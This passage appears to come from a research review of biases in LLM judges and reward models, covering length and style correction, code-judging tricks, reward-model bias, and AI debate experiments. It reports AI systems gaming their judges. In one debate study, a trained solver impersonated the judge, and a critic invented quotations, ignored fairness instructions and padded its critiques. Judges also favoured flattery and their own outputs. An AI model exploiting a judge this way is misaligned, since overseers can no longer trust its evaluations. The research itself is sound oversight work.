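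Suppose m is −0.4, φ is 1, and the model's answers are one standard deviation longer than GPT-4 Turbo's. On an instruction with h = 0, the length term is tanh(1), or about 0.76, and the model wins with probability σ(−0.4 + 0.76), or 59%. Without the length term, the probability is σ(−0.4), or 40%. The model appears better than GPT-4 Turbo, but the regression predicts it would lose most comparisons between answers of equal length.

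The length correction made the benchmark much harder to manipulate. Without the correction, GPT-4 Turbo won 22.9% of comparisons with its own standard answers when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to be detailed. With it, the figures were 41.9% and 51.6%. The concise answers may still have lost more often because they left out something useful.

A developer could try to exploit the correction by shortening a model's wrong answers, so that the regression attributes the losses to length. Dubois and colleagues limit this by penalising large values of φ.

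Length control also raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Chatbot Arena's, which is based on human votes, from 0.94 to 0.98, though the increase was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). The human voters also favoured longer answers, so if removing the LLM judge's preference for length brings its ranking closer to theirs, the judge's preference was probably stronger.

### Style control on Chatbot Arena

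LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) applies a similar regression to the human votes themselves. LMSYS, which ran Chatbot Arena, already estimated each model's strength from its wins and losses. Style control adds four terms:

P(A wins) = σ(strength of A − strength of B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

The z terms compare the two answers' lengths and their numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. For each term, LMSYS first divides the difference between the two answers' values by their sum. This gives 20/1,020, or about 0.02, for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, and 20/60, or about 0.33, for answers of 20 and 40 tokens. LMSYS then rescales the values so that the four coefficients are comparable.

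The regression coefficient was 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. Between two equally strong models, a one-unit lead in length therefore raises the chance of winning from 50% to 56%, while a one-unit lead in lists raises it to only 51%. A model that is weaker by 0.15 but has a one-unit lead in length still wins σ(−0.15 + 0.249), or 52%, of the votes, but it ranks below its opponent once the regression removes the effect of length.

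This changed the rankings. GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th place and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists was 0.111 instead of 0.031. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so the larger coefficient included part of the effect of length. The coefficient for length may likewise include the effect of something that nobody measured. LMSYS gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and more accurate. Correcting for length would then also remove some of the effect of real quality from the scores.

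Leaderboards have since added more terms to the same regression. Chen, Chiang and colleagues added emoji and emotional tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, and Scale AI added loading time. In May 2026, Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) added corrections for two biases in votes requested in the middle of an ordinary chat, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. People favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had been talking to.

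### Do newer judges still favour length?

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared nine ways of reducing bias in five LLM judges. The paper dates from April 2026, but the tests took place between April and June 2025.

To test for verbosity bias, Soumik used 50 pairs, each containing an answer and a longer version that a model had tried to write without adding facts. Another 25 pairs contained a complete answer and a version cut to about 40% of its length, so that the longer one was better. A third test presented the same content in plain prose and in markdown with headings, bullets and bold text.

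Each preference score below is the share of verdicts for the longer or formatted answer minus the share for the other, so scores run from −1 to 1. In the "combined method", the judge reasons step by step and scores five criteria, then repeats the comparison with the answers swapped.

| Judge | Preference for the longer answer | The same, with the combined method | Chose the complete answer over the cut one | Preference for markdown |
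|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.56 | 88% | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.36 | 100% | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.28 | 96% | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.14 | 100% | +0.68 |

All five judges could recognise a more complete answer, but they reacted differently to filler. With only 50 pairs, the first scores for GPT-4o and Claude are too close to zero to show a preference either way. In 16 of the pairs, the supposed expansion was actually shorter than the original, so the longer answer was not always the padded one. (One list of claims in the paper still says that every judge preferred shorter answers, which contradicts its corrected results.)

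None of the methods reliably reduced verbosity bias. The combined method shifted four of the five judges toward longer answers, although it increased agreement with human verdicts on MT-Bench from 58.0% to 69.5% for Claude and from 63.5% to 71.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. People may have favoured longer answers on MT-Bench too, so higher agreement with them doesn't necessarily mean less bias. On LLMBar, a set of pairs designed so that the worse answer looks attractive, the combined method cut Llama's accuracy from 66.5% to 53.5%, while step-by-step reasoning alone raised Claude's from 74% to 87%.

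Formatting had a larger effect than length on every judge except Llama. Soumik and a volunteer judged 30 of the same pairs and chose markdown 57% of the time, while four of the five LLM judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Two people are too few to show what people generally prefer, and these two agreed on only 53% of the pairs. Claude always chose markdown for maths but showed no preference in creative writing, so its preference may partly reflect a real gain in clarity.

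Bharadwaj and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges. The models disagreed with people most about length and vagueness. They also chose flattering answers about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

Newer LLM judges seem to penalize padding. In the October 2026 tests described earlier, padding changed the verdicts of the five newest judges mostly when it was added to the better answer. Padding either answer had little effect on the verdicts of GPT-4o, which was roughly neutral in Soumik's test. The tests did not cover formatting, so they don't show whether the preference for markdown has also disappeared.

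A penalty for length becomes a problem when the judge rejects a correct answer because a wrong one is shorter. *Style Outweighs Substance*, a 2025 benchmark study, found that LLM judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of model alignment.

### Unused functions and random names in code

Code makes it easier to separate appearance from quality, because adding a comment or an unused function doesn't change what a program does. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026) took 200 beginner-level problems in each of five programming languages, with one correct and one incorrect human-written solution to each. They asked LLM judges whether each program was correct, first in its original form and then with one of six superficial changes.

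The table shows how much each change raised or lowered the share of Python programs that a judge accepted, in percentage points. The first number is for correct programs and the second for incorrect ones.

| Change to the program | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment: "correct code" | +7.5 / +12.1 | +18.6 / +15.4 | +8.4 / +11.7 |
| Comment that an expert wrote it | −0.1 / +2.3 | −1.0 / −0.6 | +1.6 / +3.3 |
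| Comment that a beginner wrote it | −5.1 / −7.9 | −11.0 / −6.1 | −3.7 / −4.3 |
| Comments describing the wrong task | −24.2 / −19.4 | −15.5 / −4.8 | −10.9 / −13.0 |
| Variable names of 24 random letters | +2.6 / +7.7 | +8.8 / +11.7 | +4.6 / +11.7 |
| One unused function | −7.0 / −4.1 | −3.5 / +0.5 | +1.9 / +6.7 |

A single unused function had no consistent effect, but adding more made Gemini 2.0 Flash accept more programs. With eight unused functions, Python programs were about six times as long as the correct originals. Gemini accepted 89% of the correct programs, up from 80%, and 53% of the incorrect ones, up from 37%. Its average accuracy fell only from 72% to 68%, because the additional correct programs it accepted offset more than half of the new mistakes.

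Random variable names are the closest equivalent of jargon here, since they make code look complicated without adding meaning. Moon and colleagues note that human reviewers might well find such names harder to read, but they did not collect human ratings, so it is unclear whether people would share the bias. All the LLM judges date from 2025 or earlier.

Asking Gemini to write test cases before reaching a verdict reduced the effect of the superficial changes, especially on incorrect programs, but it also lowered accuracy on the original programs from 72% to 67%.

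### How a preference passes from raters to models

A slight preference among annotators can become a strong one in a reward model. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 examples from the training data for their four reward models. When only one of two answers used a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time.

The reward models relied on these features much more than people did. On the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with a strong reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the features as nearly three times as predictive of the model's preferences as of people's, but the difference in sign matters more, because the model tended to favor the features while people tended slightly to disfavor them. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed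 with the human majority on more than half of the pairs.

Part of this increase comes from turning scores into choices. A 54.4% preference for jargon corresponds to a score difference of ln(0.544/0.456), or about 0.18. A reward model that learns exactly this difference matches the annotators' preference. But if two answers are otherwise equal, the one with jargon always scores 0.18 higher, so it wins every time instead of 54.4% of the time. The same thing happens when a developer keeps only the top-scoring answer.

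Bharadwaj and colleagues found evidence that the training data causes the preference. They added examples in which the rejected answer had one of the features, then trained the reward models further. The average gap between how often the models and people chose answers with these features fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. The models also disagreed with people on fewer pairs overall (32.5%, down from 39.4%), though disagreement rose slightly for lists and flattery.

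Studies that found models became more verbose in training support the next step, in which the preference for length passes from the reward model to the finished model. Dubois and colleagues add indirect evidence. When they controlled for length, the models that fell furthest in the rankings were open models that had gone through RLHF, as one would expect if their developers had benefited from the judge's preference for length.

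There is less evidence of a feedback loop in which raters then see and reward even more of these features. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the operators of Chatbot Arena said that Meta had entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick customised "to optimize for human preference". This shows that a developer tuned a model to please voters, but the operators didn't say in the statement which features Meta changed. Repeated exposure to long, polished answers could also shift raters' expectations in either direction, but that remains a guess.

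### Penalising length can move the problem

If a reward model favours several superficial features, removing one may push training toward another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, demonstrated this by training Llama 3.2 3B with the reward

reward = reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

The experiment tested length penalties of λ = 0, 4 and 8, with four runs each. Raising the penalty from 0 to 8 shortened the average answer from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended, but it also raised the model's stated confidence from 0.80 to 0.84 and lowered its accuracy on open-ended factual questions from 56% to 41%. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Training without the penalty left both confidence and factual accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the changes.

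Lamparth and colleagues explain that a length penalty discourages hedging, and that reward models tend to give higher scores to answers that sound confident. In the experiment, confidence rose as accuracy fell, but one need not have caused the other. Shorter answers may also have reduced accuracy by giving the model less text in which to work out the facts.

A length penalty could in principle encourage sycophancy too. When Lamparth and colleagues compared eight models' responses to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, the responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others. But the penalty did not significantly change sycophancy in their training experiment, so a correlation between two features doesn't guarantee that suppressing one will increase the other.

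Corrections can also appear to work when they don't. One published method cut the average correlation between reward and length across five reward models from 0.316 to 0.037. But when Lamparth and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt, they found a bias that the average over all prompts had not shown. After the correction, four of the five models favoured shorter answers, and three of those four had a stronger length bias than before, whether the earlier bias was towards longer or shorter answers.

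They also prove that no score calculated on a fixed set of test answers can always distinguish a successful correction from one that overshoots or shifts the bias elsewhere. Whether a correction succeeds depends on which answers the model produces once training rewards it for the corrected score. Developers therefore need to use that score to select answers or train the model, then check the new answers for accuracy, length, confidence and sycophancy together. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on reducing such biases and found that none reported all the evidence this requires.

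## Whether debate corrects biased judges or carries their biases through

In debate, a second AI has the job of pointing out the judge's mistakes before the verdict, which should reduce the damage done by the judge's biases. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, who proposed debate in 2018, assumed that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. If one debater pads the argument for a false claim or appeals to the judge's opinions, the other can show why the claim is false. Honest debaters should then win more often, and training on the results should make AI systems more truthful.

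### What the argument needs from the judge

A refutation helps only if the judge knows enough to tell a real flaw from an invented one and is willing to drop an answer it already favours. Irving and Askell's guess about a threshold of judge ability reflects this requirement.

Under the formula P(choose A) = σ(d + βx), debate could make a bias less harmful in two ways. A good exchange makes the better answer look better, which increases d, so the same bias β changes fewer verdicts. Competition can also bring x, the difference between the answers in the feature the judge is biased towards, to zero. If padding wins votes, both debaters will pad, and neither will gain from it. But competition has this effect only for features that both debaters can copy. A judge who favours the first speaker, or the answer that agrees with the judge's own opinion, gives one debater an advantage that the other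 can't copy.

### A mixed record since 2022

Many early debate experiments used reading comprehension. In the usual design, which Julian Michael described in a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the debaters know a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words that the judge has not read, and they can show the judge certified quotations from it. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier results on debate. In a 2022 study, short debates did not make judges more accurate. Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that debate beat consultancy when only the debaters had the text. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger LLMs helped weaker judges, and that more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts. But Kenton and colleagues found the same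 year that debate did not consistently beat answering the question directly when judge and debaters had the same information.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported a gain from training the debaters, which earlier attempts had failed to show. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, found that debate improved on consultancy when the judge was above a certain capability level, as Irving and Askell had guessed. Pairings above that level included Claude Opus 4.6 debating before Opus 4.5, and Gemini 3.1 Pro before Gemini 3 Flash.

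### Rhetoric in detective debates

Judges may become more accurate and still be swayed by rhetoric. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested this in October 2026 with four short detective stories. In each debate, one AI accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Each side presented facts, made its argument and gave a rebuttal. The 369 participants each read one debate, without seeing the story, and decided which side was right. A correct verdict earned them an extra $0.50.

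In 64 of the 68 debates, one side used a rhetorical style. The rest were plain debates, one for each story. Each style appeared equally often on the culprit's and the innocent suspect's side. Across all four styles, verdicts shifted by 8.6 percentage points toward the side using the style, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 14.2.

| Style | What the debater did | Shift toward that side, in points | 95% interval |
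|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | Added a second reason and facts to support it | +11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| Anchoring | Kept returning to a fact from its opening | +9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Jargon | Used legal or technical language | +7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Fallacy | Relied on a fallacy, such as a false dilemma | +7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |

No single style had a statistically significant effect, and the differences between styles are well within what chance could produce. The overall figure is the average advantage over a debate with no style. Moving a style from one side to the other changes the vote by twice that, about 17 points.

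Some of this influence may be reasonable. The verbose debater gave more evidence, which a careful judge could have taken into account. The "anchoring" style also differs from the wheel-of-fortune experiment, because the debater repeats a fact from the case.

The test also left out much of what debate is supposed to contribute. When Liu and colleagues rewrote one side in a new style, they kept the opponent's words unchanged, so the opponent still argued against the accusation but could not point out a fallacy or translate the jargon. The shift might be smaller if the opponent could respond to the rewritten text.

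### Which debates they kept

Before recruiting people, Liu and colleagues showed the debates to six LLM judges. They kept a styled debate only if at least one judge switched to the styled side and none switched away from it, and they regenerated the rest until they passed. They therefore measured the 8.6-point effect on rhetoric that had already worked on a model, and the average effect of these styles could be smaller.

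The selection resembles training, because a debater that learns from an LLM judge's verdicts also keeps whatever sways the judge. The experiment suggests that some of what it learns would sway people too.

The six models chose the culprit in 13 of the 24 verdicts that the appendix lists for the plain debates (54%). They chose the culprit in 150 of 192 verdicts (78%) when the culprit's accuser used a rhetorical style, and in 53 of 192 (28%) when the innocent suspect's accuser did. Rhetoric from the innocent suspect's accuser therefore overturned 49% of the verdicts that had been correct.

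The filter guaranteed the direction of these changes and may have kept some random ones, so the totals exaggerate how easily rhetoric sways LLM judges. The differences between models are more informative, because the same filter applied to every model. Across the 64 styled debates, the number of changed verdicts was 4 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 13 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini, 17 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 23 for GPT-5.4 and 24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. There were only four stories, so these gaps may partly reflect how close a call each case was for each model.

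### The first speaker's apparent advantage

People were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues call this a substantial order effect, but they kept the speaking order the same in every version of a story, so the comparison is between two different pairs of stories. Among the 242 people whose explanations the researchers analysed, accuracy was 72% and 66% on the stories where the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 51% and 29% on the others. The second pair may have been harder. Separating order from difficulty would require running each story in both orders.

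Overall, people were right just over 51% of the time in both plain and styled debates. The stories were hard by design, because the rival was the innocent suspect whom readers of the original mystery had suspected most. In a logistic model like the one above, the estimated β is 0.37. An effect of that size would change fewer verdicts on easier cases.

Recognising the rhetoric might help judges resist it, but the evidence is weak. The 30% of participants who correctly identified the styled side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But they identified it after giving their verdict, and may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it. Participants also reported biased arguing in 49% of plain debates, almost as often as in styled ones (55%). Those who said they knew the particular bias well were no less likely to follow it.

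### Do people end up nearer the truth?

Carro and colleagues studied debates with no deliberately added rhetoric. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological developments, with one true statement in each pair. In one pair, the United States in the 1970s either banned supersonic passenger flights or funded research into them and concluded that they were not viable. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements over three rounds, with up to 100 words per turn. Judges chose a statement before and after the debate. In the consultancy condition, one copy argued for an assigned statement and the judge could question it.

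The whole project involved 507 people, but the main debate group had 92 and the consultancy group 80. The last two columns give the harmful and helpful flip rates, calculated from the published results.

| Judge and protocol | Right before | Right after | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 11% | 35% |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | 44% | 41% |
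| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% | 1% | 43% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, debate | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, debate | 91.8% | 91.3% | 6% | 63% |
| GPT-4o, debate | 86.4% | 84.9% | 6% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% | 10% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, consultancy | 84.4% | 76.6% | 14% | 23% |

After correction for multiple tests, debate significantly improved the accuracy of people and of GPT-5.2. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell after both debate and consultancy, but only the fall after consultancy was significant (for debate, p = 0.068). All these models are at least a generation behind the best available in December 2026.

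Consultancy changed many people's verdicts without improving accuracy. It overturned correct verdicts about as readily as it corrected wrong ones, yet average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale.

### How much the starting points explain

The debate group began at 41% accuracy, below the 50% expected from guessing. Even random switching would have improved its accuracy, because more people had a wrong answer to switch from. Of the 92 people, 23 switched, 19 to the right answer and 4 to the wrong one. Random switching would have moved about 13 or 14 to the right answer and the rest to the wrong one, for a net gain of 4 points. It would produce a result at least as good as the actual one only about 1.4% of the time, so the debates probably did help.

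The final accuracy is less convincing on its own. A group of 92 people could easily score 57.6% by guessing, and the 9-point lead over the consultancy group could also be due to chance.

In the same project, another 232 people read a debate and answered alone before joining a group discussion. Across them and the first 92, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. This combined group started close to 50%, so a low start can't explain its 10-point gain.

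Starting points matter even more when comparing people with LLMs. Claude Sonnet 4 began at 85%, so it had many correct verdicts to lose and few wrong ones to fix. If people had started there and kept the flip rates in the table, their accuracy would have changed by

0.147 × 35 − 0.853 × 11 ≈ −4 points

If Claude Sonnet 4 had started at 41.3%, its own rates would have produced

0.587 × 18 − 0.413 × 10 ≈ +6 points

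The rates might not stay the same, since people who know more should be harder to talk out of a correct answer. Still, the calculation shows that a judge can lose accuracy after a debate without being much easier to mislead than a person. Claude Sonnet 4 also corrected a smaller share of its errors than people did. But GPT-5.2 did better than people on both measures, so the paper's title describes LLM judges too broadly.

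Carro and colleagues offer a related explanation. Debate may help most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and the models had probably learned many of the relevant facts in training.

### Order and the limits of transfer

Weaker models lost more accuracy. Gemma 3 4B fell from 72% to 48%, worse than picking at random. Hearing both sides did not protect Gemma or Llama 3.1 8B from position bias. After the debate, Gemma was right 68% of the time when the case for the true statement came first and 27% when it came second. For Llama, the figures were 83% and 42%. Unlike the detective study, this experiment presented the same debates in both orders, so it isolates the effect of position.

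In a separate condition, 89 people read a debate and then answered a question on a different aspect of the same topic. For example, someone who learned from the debate that supersonic airliners had existed could use that knowledge on another question about them. Accuracy was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% after it, and the later score was not significantly better than guessing. Because that score was close to the main group's 57.6%, Carro and colleagues conclude that the benefit carried over. But the interval for the difference between the groups runs from −15 to +13 points, so the benefit could have been much smaller in this condition.

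### Judges who start with an opinion

People may be harder to correct on subjects they already have strong views about. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge factual claims. GPT-4o, which had access to reference sources, helped them by arguing either as a pair of debaters or as a single consultant, and the judges could ask questions in both cases. The researchers analysed 448 sessions of each kind.

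| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

The abstract reports improvements of 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics. These figures are the differences in accuracy between debate and consultancy, and the second is not statistically significant. Debate itself raised accuracy by about 7 points in both groups. Roughly half of the 15.2-point difference arose because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate.

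Consultancy is an easy baseline for debate to beat because the consultant is wrong half the time. When the consultant argued against a judge's correct first verdict, the judge abandoned that verdict in 51% of sessions. An AI consultant that usually chose the right answer would do less harm. Unaided judgement is a harder baseline, and the fact-checkers who saw two opposed AI outputs did no better than people who worked alone.

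The sceptics began almost as accurate as the other judges, so their general views had not led them to many more wrong answers. For example, someone can believe that masks work and still misjudge one of the claims, that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical masks. Comparing the two groups therefore reveals little about people whose opinions do mislead them.

After a debate, judges corrected 62% of the wrong initial verdicts they had held with low confidence, but only 33% of those they had held with high confidence. Consultancy corrected 42% of the confident errors, though the difference from debate could be chance. Debate seems better at preserving correct verdicts than at correcting confident mistakes. In Carro and colleagues' study, people who began with a false general belief also reached only 44% accuracy after seeing arguments for both sides, up from 20%.

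LLM judges responded inconsistently to debate when the same researchers instructed them to hold a false belief. After a debate, the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 4% to 20%, while that of GPT-5.2 fell from 17% to 6%. The researchers told the models to answer from the assigned point of view but to abandon it if they met strong reasons to do so. The results may therefore reflect how models handle conflicting instructions more than how they revise beliefs.

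### Training debaters against a weaker judge

In the experiments on people described here, the debaters followed prompts and did not learn from winning. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained its debaters. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an LLM judge supplies the reward. Reward hacking means earning that reward by exploiting the judge's errors instead of doing the task well.

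The Google DeepMind researchers trained a model in the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to solve difficult maths problems. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they did not train. In the baseline, the judge saw only the solution. In the debate version, the trained model also played a critic who attacked the solution. The judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share of votes that accepted the answer, and the critic's was the share that rejected it. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

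Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. The solver learned to add comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and about 90% of its answers contained them by 30% of the way through training. The judge's assessments became superficial and shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

This behaviour did not appear with a critic. The judge's verdicts remained a useful guide to correctness for much longer, and accuracy stayed close to its peak of 74.7%, compared with 72.6% in the baseline and 77.3% for a model trained directly on the right answers. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between those two. Avoiding the later collapse may matter more than the 2-point gain, because a developer without the right answers would not know when to stop training.

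However, the critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues attribute this to the judge's verbosity bias. Limits of up to 150 words stopped the critic from dominating but left it less room to explain a subtle error. The researchers think debate training will probably lead to exploitation of the judge unless developers restrict the debaters in some such way.

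The critic also learned to ignore instructions to be fair. One version of its prompt included an instruction to confirm correct solutions, but late in training the critic rarely conceded, because it received more reward for attacking. It pointed out real gaps in the solver's reasoning but also objected to trivial ambiguities in the problem.

The results were worse with a weaker judge. When the researchers stopped the judge from reasoning before its verdict and limited its response to fewer than 50 words, the critic invented quotations and put false accusations in capital letters, and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply restored accuracy almost to the normal judge's level, although the solver also used a lot of bold text and capitals.

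In another test, the researchers rewarded a critic for convincing the judge of the truth, whether the solution was right or wrong, but the critic improved only slowly. The judge may have been too hard to persuade or its verdicts too noisy, which suggests that a true claim is not always easy to defend before a weak judge. Maths also suits debate because errors are often specific enough to point out. There may be no such clear refutation in a dispute about values or a long research report.

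### Better verdicts and rewarded rhetoric

Debate can make judges more accurate on average even if rhetoric still sways them. The β of 0.37 in the detective study is close to the 0.35 in the earlier example of a judge who was right 60% of the time. In that example, the bias moved accuracy by 8 or 9 points in either direction but barely changed the average. The judges of the science debates ended up with a similar accuracy, 58.6%, so rhetoric of the same strength could have moved their accuracy by as much in either direction without noticeably changing the average.

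What debaters learn from such a judge depends partly on whether they can choose their answer. With a judge who is right 60% of the time, a debater wins 60% of the time with the right answer and 40% with the wrong one. Switching to the right answer raises the debater's win rate by 20 percentage points, while adding rhetoric raises it by 8 or 9. A debater who can choose has reason to do both, but one with an assigned position can only become more persuasive.

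The maths experiment fits this account. The solver chose its own answer and became more accurate, while the critic, which always had to argue that the solution was wrong, learned to bluff and nitpick as well as find real errors. The critic's role also explains why competition did not cancel the judge's preference for length, since long critiques pushed the judge toward rejecting solutions and the solver could not reply in the two-turn version.

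If both debaters can use the same rhetoric, its effects might cancel out, or it might obscure the evidence and make the judge less accurate. The detective study doesn't show which happens, because only one side used a style in each debate. A better test would include debates where both sides use the rhetoric and debates where the opponent can read and answer it. Developers could use several judges, so that exploiting one judge's weakness wouldn't be enough to win, but this helps only if the judges have different weaknesses.

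## Whether people and models make the same errors, and whether combining them helps

Judges can correct one another only if they make mistakes on different outputs. A shared bias makes shared errors more likely but doesn't guarantee them, since one judge may know enough about a question to reach the right verdict anyway. Judges can also share errors without any known bias, for example because they all believe the same false claim. Researchers therefore need to measure both whether people and models react alike to an irrelevant feature and how often they are wrong about the same items.

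Agreement rates don't show whether people and models make the same errors, or whether combining them helps. In tests by Norman and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched human experts on 85% of the MT-Bench pairs that the experts did not call a tie. Its Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.48. Some of the gap between the two figures probably comes from the ties rather than from chance. Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that the shared verdicts were right.

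### People and models on the same items

*Faithful or Fabricated?* cites an early comparison of human and LLM judges, which found that judges overlooked misinformation and responded to authority cues and attractive formatting. Later comparisons have found larger differences between people and models.

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, gave people and LLMs the same realistic dilemmas. The preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, describes a first study with 22 dilemmas, a representative US sample of 285 people, and GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3. People often show omission bias, preferring harm caused by doing nothing to harm caused by acting, and the models showed this bias more strongly.

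In a second study with 490 people, Cheung and colleagues found that every model except GPT-4o leaned towards answering "no", a tendency that people did not share. The wording of a question could therefore change the advice. Such a model might answer "no" both to "Should I report my colleague?" and to "Should I keep quiet about my colleague?", although the two answers recommend opposite actions.

The second result is the clearer sign of a fault, because no moral theory makes the right action depend on how someone phrases the question. A preference for inaction may be a moral position, since some theories hold that causing harm is worse than allowing it. The models did not grade outputs in either study, but a developer could easily check whether an LLM judge gives consistent verdicts when asked whether to accept an answer and when asked whether to reject it.

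People and LLM judges also differ when judging fiction. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compares stories by reasoning models, which work through a task in writing before they answer, with stories by models that do not. People preferred the reasoning model's story 55.2% of the time, while the LLM judge preferred it 98.3% of the time.

That gap alone doesn't prove bias. If the reasoning models' stories were only slightly better, readers with varied tastes might choose them 55% of the time, and a very consistent judge might choose them almost always. But on the pairs from DeepSeek, people leaned towards the model without reasoning, while the judge still chose the reasoning model's story 95% of the time. The same judge had agreed well with people on the stories used to test it, so a developer can't assume that this agreement will carry over to the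 output of newer models.

The table lists comparisons in which people and models judged the same or very similar material. The models date from 2023 to early 2026, so each row describes only the models in it.

| Feature or tendency | People | Models | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim that most people prefer one system | Followed it in 47% of cases | ChatGPT 86%, Vicuna 81%, GPT-4 0% | Both, depending on the model |
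| Pointless remark about a system | Favoured that system in 35% of cases | Vicuna 78% | Both, larger in Vicuna |
| Preference for inaction in moral dilemmas | Present | Stronger | Both, larger in models |
| Markdown formatting | Two people chose it 57% of the time | Four of five models chose it 73% to 97% of the time | Clear only in models |
| Answering "no" | Absent | Present, except in GPT-4o | Models only |
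| Flattery in an answer | Chose it about 50% of the time | Chose it about 75% to 85% of the time | Models only |
| Expressions of uncertainty | No penalty | Penalty | Models only |
| "Written by human" on a fallacious comment | Rated it 0.95 points higher out of 5 | No clear change | People only |

A person could therefore help offset an LLM judge's bias toward flattery, and an LLM judge could help offset a person's trust in human authors. When both share a bias, their combined vote is still skewed in that direction.

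### Self-preference

Self-preference is an LLM judge's tendency to favour its own outputs or those of its model family. It has no exact human counterpart in oversight, because raters seldom grade answers they wrote themselves. The closest counterpart is a rater's tendency to reward answers that agree with their own opinion.

As with GPT-4 in the CoBBLEr tests, a judge may pick its own answers because they are better. Checking only cases where its answer is wrong doesn't fully solve the problem, because a model that got a question wrong is also likely to misjudge it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore compares the judge's treatment of its own wrong answer with its treatment of a wrong answer from an equally capable model. In outline,

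self-preference = P(judge prefers its own wrong answer) − P(judge prefers the other model's wrong answer)

Suppose a judge prefers its own wrong answers to correct ones 40% of the time, and prefers another model's wrong answers to correct ones 35% of the time. Its self-preference is 5 percentage points, and the other 35 reflect the difficulty of the questions.

*Play Favorites* (2025) uses human scores to account for quality, in a regression that tests whether a judge scores its own answers higher than their quality would predict. GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so for their own answers and for those of other models in their families, and correcting for length made almost no difference. Llama 3 8B scored its own answers lower than predicted.

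In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a more recent study from medicine, every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than a panel of outside judges did. The effect remained after corrections for answer position and for how generously each judge scored, and removing the scoring guide did not weaken it. Revealing which model wrote each answer reduced the effect by about 8%, rather than increasing it as one would expect, so hiding the names offers little protection.

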